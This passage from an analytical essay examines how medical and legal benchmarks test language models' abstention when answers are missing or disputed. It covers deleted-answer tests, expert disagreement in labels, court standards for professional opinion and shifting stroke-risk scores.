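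The models also rarely chose "I don't know" when "None of the above" was also available. The instructions were to pick "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out the other options and "I don't know" if they could not. On average they chose "I don't know" in 5% of the JAMA cases and a wrong answer in 71%. For some models, adding "I don't know" increased wrong answers. GPT-5.2's rate of wrong answers rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases, although it fell by 2 on MedQA. With a sample of 400 questions per dataset, changes this small are weak evidence that the option itself causes more wrong answers.

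### The humility deficit

Guo and colleagues define the "humility deficit" as the gap between two scores:

humility deficit = accuracy when the right answer is present − abstention rate when it is missing

The deficit generally grew with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Guo and colleagues conclude that making models larger improves exam performance without a matching improvement in caution.

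The measure can be misleading. Suppose a small model gets 40% of ordinary questions right and abstains on 20% of those with no right answer, while a larger model gets 90% right and abstains on 50%. The deficit doubles from 20 points to 40, although the larger model is better at both tasks. Guo and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all their models, but in their results on the JAMA cases it abstained about 50% of the time with "None of the above", compared with 30% for GPT-4o and less than 25% for every Gemma 3 model.

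The deficit also can't measure needless abstention. The models had no abstention option when the right answer was present, so a model that chose "None of the above" whenever it was offered would get a perfect abstention score. Handler and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing abstention on both halves of each set.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped a little, raising abstention by an average of 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases. Kirichenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that abstention fell after reasoning fine-tuning, but prompting a model to reason is a much smaller change than retraining it.

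### Hiding the question or removing a fact

*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedQAbstain, a benchmark that removes the right answer from medical exam questions and adds the option "I abstain". One condition also hides the question, so the model sees only a list of answers. This condition makes it unlikely that models pick a wrong diagnosis because it seems close enough to the right one.

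Leading models still rarely abstained. No medical knowledge can justify choosing between pancreatitis and diverticulitis for a patient the model knows nothing about. The more likely cause is the format, because models have learned to choose an option when given a list. They could have learned this from the kind of grading Kalai and colleagues describe, in which a guess can raise a score but not lower it. But models that guess on exam questions may not do so in a conversation with a patient.

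In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) kept the correct answer among the options and removed information from the question instead. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, uses about 1,000 questions each from MedQA and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. GPT-4.1-mini identified the fact most needed to answer each question correctly and rewrote the question without it. The benchmark includes the original and rewritten questions, each with and without an option to abstain. The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and small open models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families.

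Machcha and colleagues measured models' uncertainty by conformal prediction, which gives each question a set of plausible answers, with larger sets for less certain models. For most models, adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty more than removing the key fact did. Doing both had the largest effect. The researchers conclude that an explicit way to abstain matters more than changes to the question.

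Part of this result follows from the design, because only the versions with an option to abstain could show any abstention. Adding a fifth choice to four others can also enlarge the set of plausible answers even if the model hasn't detected a problem. It is more useful to compare complete and incomplete questions when both allow abstention. Abstention and uncertainty tended to be higher for the incomplete ones, which suggests that the models detected some of the omissions.

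People checked 49 of the incomplete questions and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38. The Qwen models in this check abstained on only 5 of those 38 (13% recall) and on 2 of the other 11. The prompt probably discouraged abstaining, because it stated that one of the options was correct and asked for the model's "best effort". The 11 questions that a clinician could still answer resemble the determinable cases in *ClinDet-Bench*.

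### When the right precedent is missing

Demir's study includes generative models and "System One" decision models, named after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Decision models are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. This format suits a lawyer who has a passage and a few candidate cases and needs to know which case, if any, supports the passage. TypeSafe released the first decision model, Jev, in September 2026.

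In 1,670 of the 5,314 CaseHOLD items, Demir replaced the true holding with a similarly worded one from another case. Every item had the option "None of these". The table gives two error rates for each model: how often it picked a holding when the true one was missing, and how often it abstained when the true one was present. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the model abstained when the true holding was missing.

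| Model | Wrong pick when missing | Needless abstention | Rise in abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% | 43.7 |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 41.0% | 9.5% | 49.5 |
| pplx-decider (Perplexity) | 56.5% | 1.8% | 41.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 29.7 |
| *Generative models* | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 58.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 31.4 |
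| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | 7.7% | 27.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 30.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 12.3 |

Apart from Qwen3-8B, Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also withheld an answer on about a quarter of the items that had one. Gemini's responses depended most on whether the true holding was present. Wrong picks alone are a poor measure because a model can avoid them by abstaining too often. An untrained Qwen3-8B picked a wrong holding in only 21.8% of the items without a true one, fewer than Jev, but it abstained on 58.1% of the items that had one. After Demir trained it on correct answers, wrong picks rose to 38.1%, but needless abstention fell to 7.2%, which made it much better overall at detecting whether the true holding was missing. A copy trained only on Jev's probabilities, with no answer key, behaved almost exactly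 like Jev.

Decision models have the advantage that users can choose how high the probability of "None of these" must be before the model abstains. The AUROC of that probability ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. It was highest for pplx-decider, whose default answers included many more wrong picks than Jev's. But at Gemini's rate of needless abstention, even pplx-decider would recognise only 57.7% of the items without a true holding, compared with Gemini's 62.2%.

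The comparison puts generative models at a disadvantage. Most of the six are small and inexpensive, and Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none, except for GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting. Gemini, the best of them, was also the most expensive at 66 cents per 1,000 questions, about 55 times the price of pplx-decider. The results therefore show what a cheap, quick check can do, not how a flagship model would perform if it reasoned at length. The flagship models in the Arctic science test by Wilcox and colleagues responded only weakly when the right answer was removed, which gives little reason to expect much better results from them here.

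How useful an abstention is also depends on how often the right holding is missing in practice. It was missing from 31% of items in Demir's test, but a law firm's search tool might leave it out only 5% of the time. At the same error rates, Jev would then abstain on about 28 of every 100 questions, about 25 of them needlessly. Gemini would abstain on about 7, 4 of them needlessly.

### Combining two models

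Demir also tested whether a second model could catch the first one's errors. His "agreement gate" accepts an answer only if a generative model and a decision model choose the same option, and otherwise sends the item to a person. He also tried using the decision model to reject the generative model's answers, and using the generative model only when the decision model had low confidence.

With the agreement gate, pairing Gemini with pplx-decider cut wrong citations from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person checks an item whose true holding was there all along, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir calls that ratio *k* and scores each policy by

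cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

If each wrong citation counts as much as *k* unnecessary reviews, the total penalty per 100 items is 18.4*k* + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4*k* + 12.7 for the gated pair. The pair is therefore better once *k* exceeds about 1.1. At *k* = 5, the penalty is 95 for Gemini alone and about 60 for the pair. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fall to about 2% or less.

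Demir knows of no estimate of *k* for legal research, and *k* presumably differs between a rough first search and an appeal brief. The cost score also doesn't count items that the system correctly flags because the true holding is missing, though a lawyer still has to find an authority for those. Gemini alone flags about 19 such items in every 100.

### What a deleted option measures

If the question about the patient with the inflamed appendix had no list of options, doctors and a competent model would answer "appendicitis". The facts about the patient are complete, doctors agree about the diagnosis and nobody needs new evidence. Deleting the correct option makes the list faulty but leaves the question answerable, so the item contains none of the six kinds of unknown that matter in medicine and law.

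A model can therefore do well on these tests by knowing more medicine, because the better it knows the right answer, the more easily it can see that the answer is missing. That skill doesn't help with the woman who has atrial fibrillation and a rare bleeding disorder, where the model has to recognise that the evidence doesn't exist. With the tenant's unanswered question about subtenants, the model has to distinguish the absence of a binding decision from a failure to find one. A high score on deleted-answer items shows that a model rejects wrong options, but it is little evidence that the model would recognise either of these questions as open.

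A low score can also have more than one cause. A model might choose cholecystitis because it misread the scan, which is a model gap, or because it treats choosing an option as required. Researchers could separate these causes by first asking each question without options and keeping only the questions the model answers correctly. Watanabe and colleagues did something similar when they tested models only on the clinical scores the models could explain.

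Some of the edited questions are also faulty. In a 2025 *JAMA Network Open* study, Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the right answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and had a clinical expert review them. The expert confirmed the new option as the only correct one in 68 of them, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. In a test that kept all 100, even an ideal model might abstain only about 68 times. The problem could be worse for questions like "What would you do next?", because the second-best step is often reasonable when the best one isn't available.

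Faulty items don't explain the whole failure, though. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy in Bedi's study fell by up to 38% after the replacement. PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* adds that the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were told to reason step by step.

A more direct check is whether models that do well on deleted-answer items also hold back when they should in conversation. Handler and colleagues gave the same five models 861 health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, and 191 questions that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. Language models judged the replies using rubrics. These are the rates of premature answers without the safety prompt:

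| Model | MedQA, right answer deleted | HealthBench | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 34% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 21% | 74% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 24% | 90% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 45% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 25% | 59% |

The models' ranking on the deleted-answer items had a Spearman correlation of 0.2 with their ranking on HealthBench and −0.1 with their ranking on the adversarial questions. Claude, for example, was worst on the deleted-answer items but best on the adversarial questions, and Gemini was best on the deleted-answer items but second worst on HealthBench. Five models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but these results give a hospital no reason to choose a chatbot by its score on deleted-answer items.

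The HealthBench results also depend on whether the question suggests an emergency. When physicians judged that a question lacked needed context but contained no sign of danger, the models answered prematurely 73% to 96% of the time. The rate was 5% to 36% when the question also suggested an emergency. An exam item with the correct option removed can't show this difference, because it doesn't involve a patient who might mention a warning sign.

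### When the right option really is missing

The best defence of these tests is that incomplete lists are common in real work. An emergency doctor may be considering three diagnoses when the patient has a fourth. Doctors call settling on a diagnosis too early "premature closure", and Handler and colleagues describe it as a recognised contributor to diagnostic error. A legal search tool can return ten cases that discuss remedies but miss the one that supports the lawyer's argument. Demir cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI errors, in which 933 of 2,203 involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support.

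This is a good reason to keep the tests for software that chooses from a list, such as a tool that assigns diagnosis codes or checks citations. The tests would be closer to real use if the lists came from actual searches. Demir acknowledges that his replacement holdings represent only one kind of absence. A case may also have been overruled, come from the wrong jurisdiction, or not exist. A model could pass his test by comparing the wording of a passage and a holding, and still recommend an overruled case.

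From "None of these" alone, the lawyer also can't tell whether to keep searching. She should keep looking if the right case exists but the search missed it, but if no court has decided the point, more searching will waste her client's money and she should prepare arguments for both sides. A test of this distinction would need both kinds of question, including some that lawyers have researched thoroughly and found undecided. Deleting answers from an exam can't produce undecided questions, because every exam question originally had a correct answer.

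## Professional consensus as the test of what is known

To find questions that a profession hasn't settled, a test designer usually has to ask its members. Several doctors or lawyers judge the same case separately. The designer then combines their answers into a label, and the rule for combining them largely decides which questions count as unknown.

### From votes to labels

Suppose five doctors consider the 78-year-old mother whose bleed was in her brain. Three would restart her anticoagulant and two would not. Under a majority rule, the test designer labels the question "restart" and treats the answer as known. Under a unanimity rule, the designer labels the question unknown or discards it. The designer can also keep the full distribution, 60% for restarting and 40% against, and compare a model's answers with it.

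A simple way to measure the disagreement is to count the pairs of doctors who disagree. If *a* of *n* doctors say yes and *b* say no, the share of pairs that disagree is

D = 2*ab* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

For the mother, this is 2 × 3 × 2 / (5 × 4) = 0.6. Six of the ten pairs of doctors disagree, the maximum for five people answering a yes-or-no question. Yet her case gets the same majority label as one on which all five doctors agreed.

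Chance also strongly affects the results of small panels. If 60% of all doctors would restart the drug, a panel of five drawn at random would still have a majority against restarting about 32% of the time. Requiring unanimity makes the label depend on the size of the panel. On this question, two randomly chosen doctors would agree 52% of the time, but five would agree only 9% of the time. A designer who asks two doctors will therefore find a "consensus" on about half of the questions that divide the profession 60 to 40. Larger panels can miss a real consensus. Even when 95% of doctors give the same answer, a panel of five is unanimous only 77% of the time, so a unanimity rule would label nearly a quarter of such questions unknown.

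Many projects ask two people the same question and bring in a third if they disagree. Elangovan and colleagues argue that the third person's answer is just another opinion, since a different third person might have sided with the other person.

### What divided the doctors in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 doctors made for HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that Handler and colleagues also used. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's reply and a criterion, such as referring the user to emergency care, and doctors judge whether the reply meets the criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. This is less disagreement than chance would produce, since they marked 77% of the cases as met, and two doctors who did that at random would disagree about 35%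 of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas then examined how much the marks depended on the doctor and the criterion, since some doctors are more lenient than others and some criteria are easier to meet. The doctor's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the marks and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% at the level of the individual case. That 81.8% includes differences in quality between replies as well as disagreement between doctors, because the statistical model had no separate term for how good each reply was. For example, if one reply sends a patient with chest pain to hospital and another doesn't, the difference in their marks adds to the 81.8% even when two doctors agree about both replies.

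The disagreement was also hard to explain. The criterion accounted for only 3.6% to 6.9% of it, depending on the method. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and leaving out the votes of seven doctors with unusual marking habits lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. A classifier that used features such as reply length predicted disagreement with an AUROC of 0.58, and classifiers that used the full text did no better than guessing.

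Some of the disagreement may arise because the same doctor would judge the same case differently a second time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. When the biopsy showed atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer), they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Nobody in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so its data can't be used to measure this inconsistency.

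The most surprising result concerns 8,526 cases in which a separate group of doctors classified the uncertainty in the user's question. They called it reducible if more information or clearer wording would remove it, and irreducible if the medicine itself was ambiguous.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
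| At least some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Doctors disagreed no more on questions where the medicine is ambiguous than on questions with no uncertainty, probably because they were judging replies rather than answering the medical questions themselves. Suppose a model tells the daughter that specialists are divided over restarting the drug after a bleed in the brain. The mother's neurologist and cardiologist would treat her differently, but both can agree that the reply acknowledges the uncertainty. When a question lacks a fact, the judges may picture different patients and disagree about whether the reply asked for enough information. Questions about seeking context produced the most disagreement of HealthBench's seven groups, at 30.0%.

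The classification may also have contributed, because a question entered the "irreducible" group only if doctors agreed it was ambiguous. Questions on which doctors disagree about whether the answer is known are some of the hardest for a detector, and they may have ended up in another group.

The study gives designers a reason to fill in missing facts before they interpret a split vote as a professional dispute, but it doesn't show that doctors agree on contested questions. The benefit may be modest, since the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Also, 94.1% of the cases had only two judges, so most disagreements were ties with no majority to record.

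### Doctors and models on the same ambiguous cases

In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 20 emergency physicians answer the clinical question itself, which was how soon a person needs care. Five physicians rated each case, choosing from four levels: monitor at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). They could choose two neighbouring levels if both were reasonable. Of the 667 cases with usable ratings, the researchers classified 217 as ambiguous.

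Their rule averages the squared distance between every pair of votes and calls a case ambiguous if the result is above 0.75. If three doctors choose C and two choose D, six of the ten pairs are one level apart, so the average is 0.6. The case counts as consensus, with the label C, even though two of the five doctors would have sent the patient to the emergency department immediately. If four doctors choose D and one chooses B, the average is 1.6 and the case is ambiguous, although only one doctor dissented. The rule works well for finding cases where opinions are far apart, but some of the "consensus" cases are as divided as the mother's.

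The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each one about every case five times. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on the clear cases, matching the reference label 85% of the time. Its match rate fell to about 72% when it replied in ordinary conversation instead of choosing a letter, mainly because its replies understated the urgency.

On the ambiguous cases, no model's answers closely matched the spread of the doctors' votes. A model's five answers would have to move by an average of 0.82 to 0.96 levels to match the doctors' distribution. Linzmayer and colleagues also pooled the answers of the three models named above, which brought them closer to the doctors' votes, but one level still received more than half of the pooled answers in 91.2% of the ambiguous cases. The doctors' votes were comparably concentrated in only 8.3%. On average, the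 pooled answers were also about a third of a level more urgent than the doctors' votes.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, which had to choose one letter while the doctors could choose two. Asking one model five times is also more like asking one doctor five times than asking five doctors. The results show that a model's repeated answers are a poor guide to whether the profession is divided, but the model might still identify the dispute if asked about it directly.

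Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 doctors' votes on medical cases and asked it to explain the disagreement and choose a level of care. An emergency physician who hadn't voted then reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases, rating GPT-5.4's explanations 4.75 out of 5 on average but agreeing with its chosen level in only 10. One patient had pupils of different sizes after a head injury. GPT-5.4 and the physician identified the same deciding question, whether the difference was new, but GPT-5.4 recommended monitoring at home and the physician recommended the emergency department. The patient's family might know the answer, so a question that appears contested may really be missing a fact.

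Showing a model the votes can mislead it if the votes are wrong. The researchers took 20 emergencies on which all the doctors had agreed and attached split votes from other cases. GPT-5.4 chose a less urgent level in six of them, and in one of those six it recommended staying at home.

### What split votes do to a score

Disagreement among experts limits how well anyone can score on a test. Elangovan and colleagues reason that an expert's expected accuracy equals the share of experts who back the majority label. On 100 questions that divide doctors three to two, a typical doctor would score about 60 and have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching 80. If nine in ten doctors agreed on each question, that chance would be 99%. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 50 on either test, only about 10 points below the typical doctor on the disputed questions.

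Elangovan and colleagues checked this on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Five radiologists had supplied the reference labels. Three other radiologists, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 read the same X-rays. The table shows their accuracy at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, by how many of the five reference radiologists agreed.

| Agreement on the label | X-rays | Radiologists | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 |
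|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 60% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 76% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

The models seem almost as good as the radiologists on the most disputed X-rays, but they are 26 points worse when the label is certain. A developer who tested only on disputed images could conclude that the models were ready to replace radiologists.

The radiologists scored 90% on the X-rays with a four-to-one split, well above the 80% that the theory predicts. This suggests that the lone dissenting vote was often a slip rather than the view of a fifth of the profession. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 and the radiologists had similar overall F1 scores (0.66 and 0.68), which give equal weight to precision and recall. On the unanimously labelled X-rays, Gemini scored 0.35 and the radiologists 0.70, but this comparison is weak because only about six of those X-rays showed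 an enlarged heart.

Majority labels also cause a problem for detectors of unknowns. If the answer key is "restart", a model that gives the two dissenting doctors' view is marked wrong, and one that explains the disagreement is marked as abstaining needlessly. The model that states the majority's view as fact scores best. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This would also test a detector directly, since a good one should flag more questions as agreement falls.

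### How far lawyers agree

Agreement among lawyers varies widely with the question. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) had two legally trained annotators judge 1,015 pairs, each made up of a passage from a French court decision and an article of the Civil Code. The annotators judged whether the court had applied the article without naming it, and they agreed on 66.6% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.33.

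Those pairs were unusually difficult because the researchers had kept only pairs that OpenAI's o3 model classified as matches. On a separate sample of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the same two people agreed on 98. An agreement rate therefore reflects the choice of questions at least as much as it reflects the profession.

Agreement on other legal tasks covers a similar range. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged how far each description of an AI system complied with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as kappa but allows more than two raters), was 0.651, which the paper describes as too low for strong conclusions. When the annotators for *JUDGEBERT* (2025) assessed whether a simplified text preserved the legal meaning of the original, alpha was 0.10. In the Korean fire-safety study by Chae and colleagues, two of the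 researchers reached a kappa of 0.88 when marking a model's answers, but they only had to compare each answer with the fire agency's official one.

Reports of majority agreement can make disputed labels look settled. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three annotators labelled 500 legal queries, and at least two of them agreed on 96%, but alpha was only 0.615. When three annotators choose between two labels, at least two must always agree. If they chose at random among three equally likely labels, at least two would still agree 78% of the time.

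The best classifier tested by Floro and colleagues was somewhat more likely to raise a false alarm on pairs that the legal annotators had disputed. They found that two-thirds of its false alarms fell on disputed pairs. However, a false alarm can happen only when the correct answer is no, and 56% of those pairs were disputed.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports a closer match, with models less certain on questions where the annotators agreed less. The annotators read a court's opinion and the dissent together, and both they and the models could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common mismatch was that the model chose "unknown" while a person took a side. The models in *AcuityBench* seemed far too sure by comparison, perhaps partly because they had no "unknown" option.

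### How legal datasets settle disputes

Dataset makers usually delete such disagreements, which makes them hard to study. Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, reviewed how the makers of legal datasets handle conflicting annotations. None of the datasets he analysed retained any trace of disagreement, and many of the accompanying papers gave little information about how the final labels were decided.

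Where researchers do describe how they resolved disagreements, one person usually made the final decision. Floro and colleagues sent the 339 disputed pairs, one-third of the dataset, to another annotator, who sided with the stricter of the first two annotators in 73.5% of cases. A more lenient annotator could have changed many of these labels. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), a legally trained arbiter also settled every dispute, but the researchers published all the original labels, so others can see which questions were close.

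Annotators can also reach consensus through discussion. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), annotators classified how US judges interpret statutes. They discussed the paragraphs they disagreed on and revised their instructions, and the dataset contains only their final labels. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese court decisions, tells annotators to discuss routine disagreements among themselves, take conceptual ones to an expert, and keep a file of difficult issues. That file could be more useful than the finished labels to someone building a test of unknowns.

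Discussion can remove mistakes, but it can also persuade a junior annotator to give up a reasonable view. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* tries to separate mistakes from reasonable differences of view by having some annotators label the same text twice. If a lawyer contradicts her own earlier answer, her disagreement with a colleague may mean little. Some disagreement comes from the way researchers ask. In *LeMAJ* (2025), legal experts' agreement about whether answers were correct improved by 11% when they marked small pieces of each answer instead of scoring the whole answer out of five.

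### How courts define professional opinion

Courts can't disregard disagreement between experts, because the trial is often about that disagreement. The leading English case on medical negligence is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam fractured his pelvis during electroconvulsive therapy, which the hospital gave him without a muscle relaxant. Some doctors used relaxants routinely and others thought them too risky. The judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

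The *Bolam* test doesn't require majority support. In the mother's case, it would protect the two doctors who would leave the drug off as well as the three who would restart it. The responsible body can be very small. In *De Freitas v O'Brien* (1995), the Court of Appeal accepted that about eleven specialist spinal surgeons could form a responsible body in a field of more than a thousand orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons.

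This left a risk that doctors could excuse almost anything by finding colleagues who did the same. The House of Lords addressed that risk in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital with breathing difficulties suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when called. She said she wouldn't have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether that would have been reasonable. The court held that a professional opinion must have a logical basis and that its supporters must have weighed the risks against the benefits. It added that judges would rarely find an expert's view illogical. The court accepted the view of the doctor's experts, so the family lost.

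*Bolam* also no longer governs what doctors must tell patients. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a UK doctor has to disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, whatever other doctors usually mention.

Courts must also decide whether a jury should hear an expert's opinion at all. In *Frye v United States* (1923), a defendant wanted to rely on an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The court refused because the technique hadn't gained "general acceptance" in its field. Seventy years later, in *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the US Supreme Court held that federal judges must assess reliability themselves. Two families had claimed that a morning-sickness drug caused their children's birth defects, and lower courts had rejected their experts' reanalyses of published data as not generally accepted.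 Under *Daubert*, a judge considers whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and whether the field accepts it. Some states, including New York, still use a version of *Frye*.

Neither rule requires experts to agree on the conclusion. Two cardiologists can accept the same trials and statistical methods, disagree about the mother, and both give evidence. A dataset label that records only their conclusions omits their agreement on the trials and methods.

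Designers could follow *Bolam* and *Bolitho* by accepting more than one answer. In the mother's case, "restart" and "don't restart" would both be acceptable if each were backed by sound reasons, and a model would be wrong only if it recommended something that no responsible group of doctors supports. The tests don't translate perfectly, because courts use *Bolam* to decide who pays damages. A doctor who picks one of two reasonable treatments isn't negligent, but a model should also disclose the disagreement, as Freedman thought doctors should.

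### Where consensus misleads

A whole profession can be wrong. In *Helling v Carey* (1974), a woman of 32 had lost much of her sight to glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors didn't routinely test people under 40 for glaucoma, which is rare at that age. The Washington State Supreme Court held her doctors liable anyway, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Many doctors criticised the decision, but the case shows that unanimous practice doesn't always settle what doctors ought to do. Consensus can also fall behind the evidence, as it may have done for a time with aspirin.

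Agreement is most convincing when experts reach it independently. If each of five doctors has an 80% chance of being right and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if all five learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook, asking five is no better than asking one. Language models may also agree because they learned the same error.

A panel's consensus also depends on who is on it. Every doctor who voted in *AcuityBench* was an emergency physician, and 17 of the 20 worked in urban hospitals. Family doctors, who see many more minor illnesses, might have told more of the same patients to wait. Nurses and rural doctors might have considered how far away the nearest hospital was. A panel can also be unanimous because it includes none of the specialists who disagree.

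Professional consensus sometimes differs between countries. A woman of 42 with an average risk of breast cancer might ask whether she should have routine mammograms. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends them every two years from the age of 40, while England's screening programme first invites women at around 50 and then every three years. Both policies rest largely on the same research. If a test labels the question "yes", the label should specify that the answer applies to the United States.

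In law, consensus is weaker still, because even unanimous lawyers can't settle the subtenant's question before a court does.

### The case for using it anyway

The best argument for consensus is that the alternatives also depend on expert judgement or arrive too late. Outcomes can't show whether one patient's treatment was the right decision, even though they look more objective. Guidelines come from panels whose members discuss and sometimes vote. Someone has to judge whether a trial's results apply to a woman who has just had a bleed. A court ruling settles a legal question, but most disputes end before an appeals court hears them, and a tenant who needs advice now can't wait for a ruling.

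Designers can ask each expert for an answer and then ask separately whether the profession has established it, rather than rely on a bare majority. Five doctors might all restart a drug for a patient with a rare bleeding disorder while agreeing that nobody has good evidence for doing so. Labeling by majority would mark "restart" as known, although the question is open.

When the first votes split, the designer can show the experts one another's reasons, supply any missing fact they mention, and ask again. If the mother's doctors agree once they learn that the bleed was small and that surgeons have repaired its cause, the original question was missing facts. If one of them had misread the scan, the split came from that mistake. If they still disagree after seeing the same facts and each other's arguments, the designer has good grounds for calling the question contested, at least among doctors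 of that kind, in that country, on that date.

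## When guidance and law change

An answer can stop being correct even though nothing about the patient, the client or the question has changed, so anyone who labels a question as known has to add when and where it is known. For example, the doctor treating Joan, the fictional 78-year-old with atrial fibrillation, wants to know whether her risk of stroke is high enough to recommend an anticoagulant. The doctor doesn't know whether Joan has diabetes, but Joan has none of the other conditions that stroke scores count, including vascular disease (narrowed or blocked arteries).

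### One patient and several stroke scores

*Tailored Practical Management of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* reports that under the older CHADS2 score, patients with 2 or more points were candidates for an anticoagulant. Joan has 1 point and diabetes would give her a second, so the doctor can't tell whether she would be a candidate under that score without knowing whether she has diabetes.

The European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC Guidelines* (2024) use a different score, CHA2DS2-VA. It gives 2 points for being 75 or over, 1 for being 65 to 74 and 1 for vascular disease, and otherwise keeps the CHADS2 points. The society recommends an anticoagulant for patients with 2 or more points and advises doctors to consider it for those with 1. Joan now reaches the threshold on age alone, so her doctor can answer the question without testing her for diabetes.

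Two other rules give the same result. Before 2024, European doctors used CHA2DS2-VASc, which adds a point for women. *Relationships, Current Issues, Safety and Efficacy of Oral Anticoagulation in Cancer Patients* (2023) reports that US guidelines also used it, while Canada used CHADS-65, an algorithm that recommends an anticoagulant from age 65.

| Rule | Points for Joan's age | Her possible total | Anticoagulant recommended? |
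|---|---|---|---|
| CHADS2, threshold of 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 | Depends on diabetes |
| CHA2DS2-VASc, threshold of 3 for women | 2 | 3 to 4 | Yes |
| CHA2DS2-VA, threshold of 2 | 2 | 2 to 3 | Yes |
| CHADS-65 | Not scored | Not scored | Yes |

Joan is no more likely to have a stroke than she was before. *Stroke Prevention in Atrial Fibrillation* puts the rate at 2.8% a year for a CHADS2 score of 1 and 4.0% for a score of 2. The European Society of Cardiology notes that most scores set the threshold for treatment at a risk of 0.6% to 1.0% a year, and Joan's risk is well above that on either estimate. Part of the explanation is that newer anticoagulants cause about half as many bleeds inside the skull as warfarin, so doctors can justify giving them to more people.

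Even the meaning of "high risk" depends on which version of a classification is used. In one classification of CHADS2 scores, 0 is low risk, 1 or 2 is moderate and 3 or more is high. Joan is then at moderate risk whether or not she has diabetes. If high risk starts at 2, as in the worked examples for *ClinDet-Bench*, her class is undetermined because it depends on whether she has diabetes.

The choice of score also depends on where Joan lives. The European society recommends CHA2DS2-VA only where no other score has been validated locally. Japan's *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* kept CHADS2, although specialists disagreed about the choice. It was kept partly because a simple score encourages non-specialists to assess risk at all, and partly because the factors added in CHA2DS2-VASc didn't significantly predict strokes among untreated Japanese patients. The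 *JCS/JHRS 2024 Guideline Focused Update on Management of Cardiac Arrhythmias* still refers to CHADS2 for starting treatment. It also discusses a newer Japanese score, which predicted strokes better in one study but not significantly better in another. A model that calls CHADS2 obsolete, as it is in Europe, would therefore be wrong if Joan lives in Japan.

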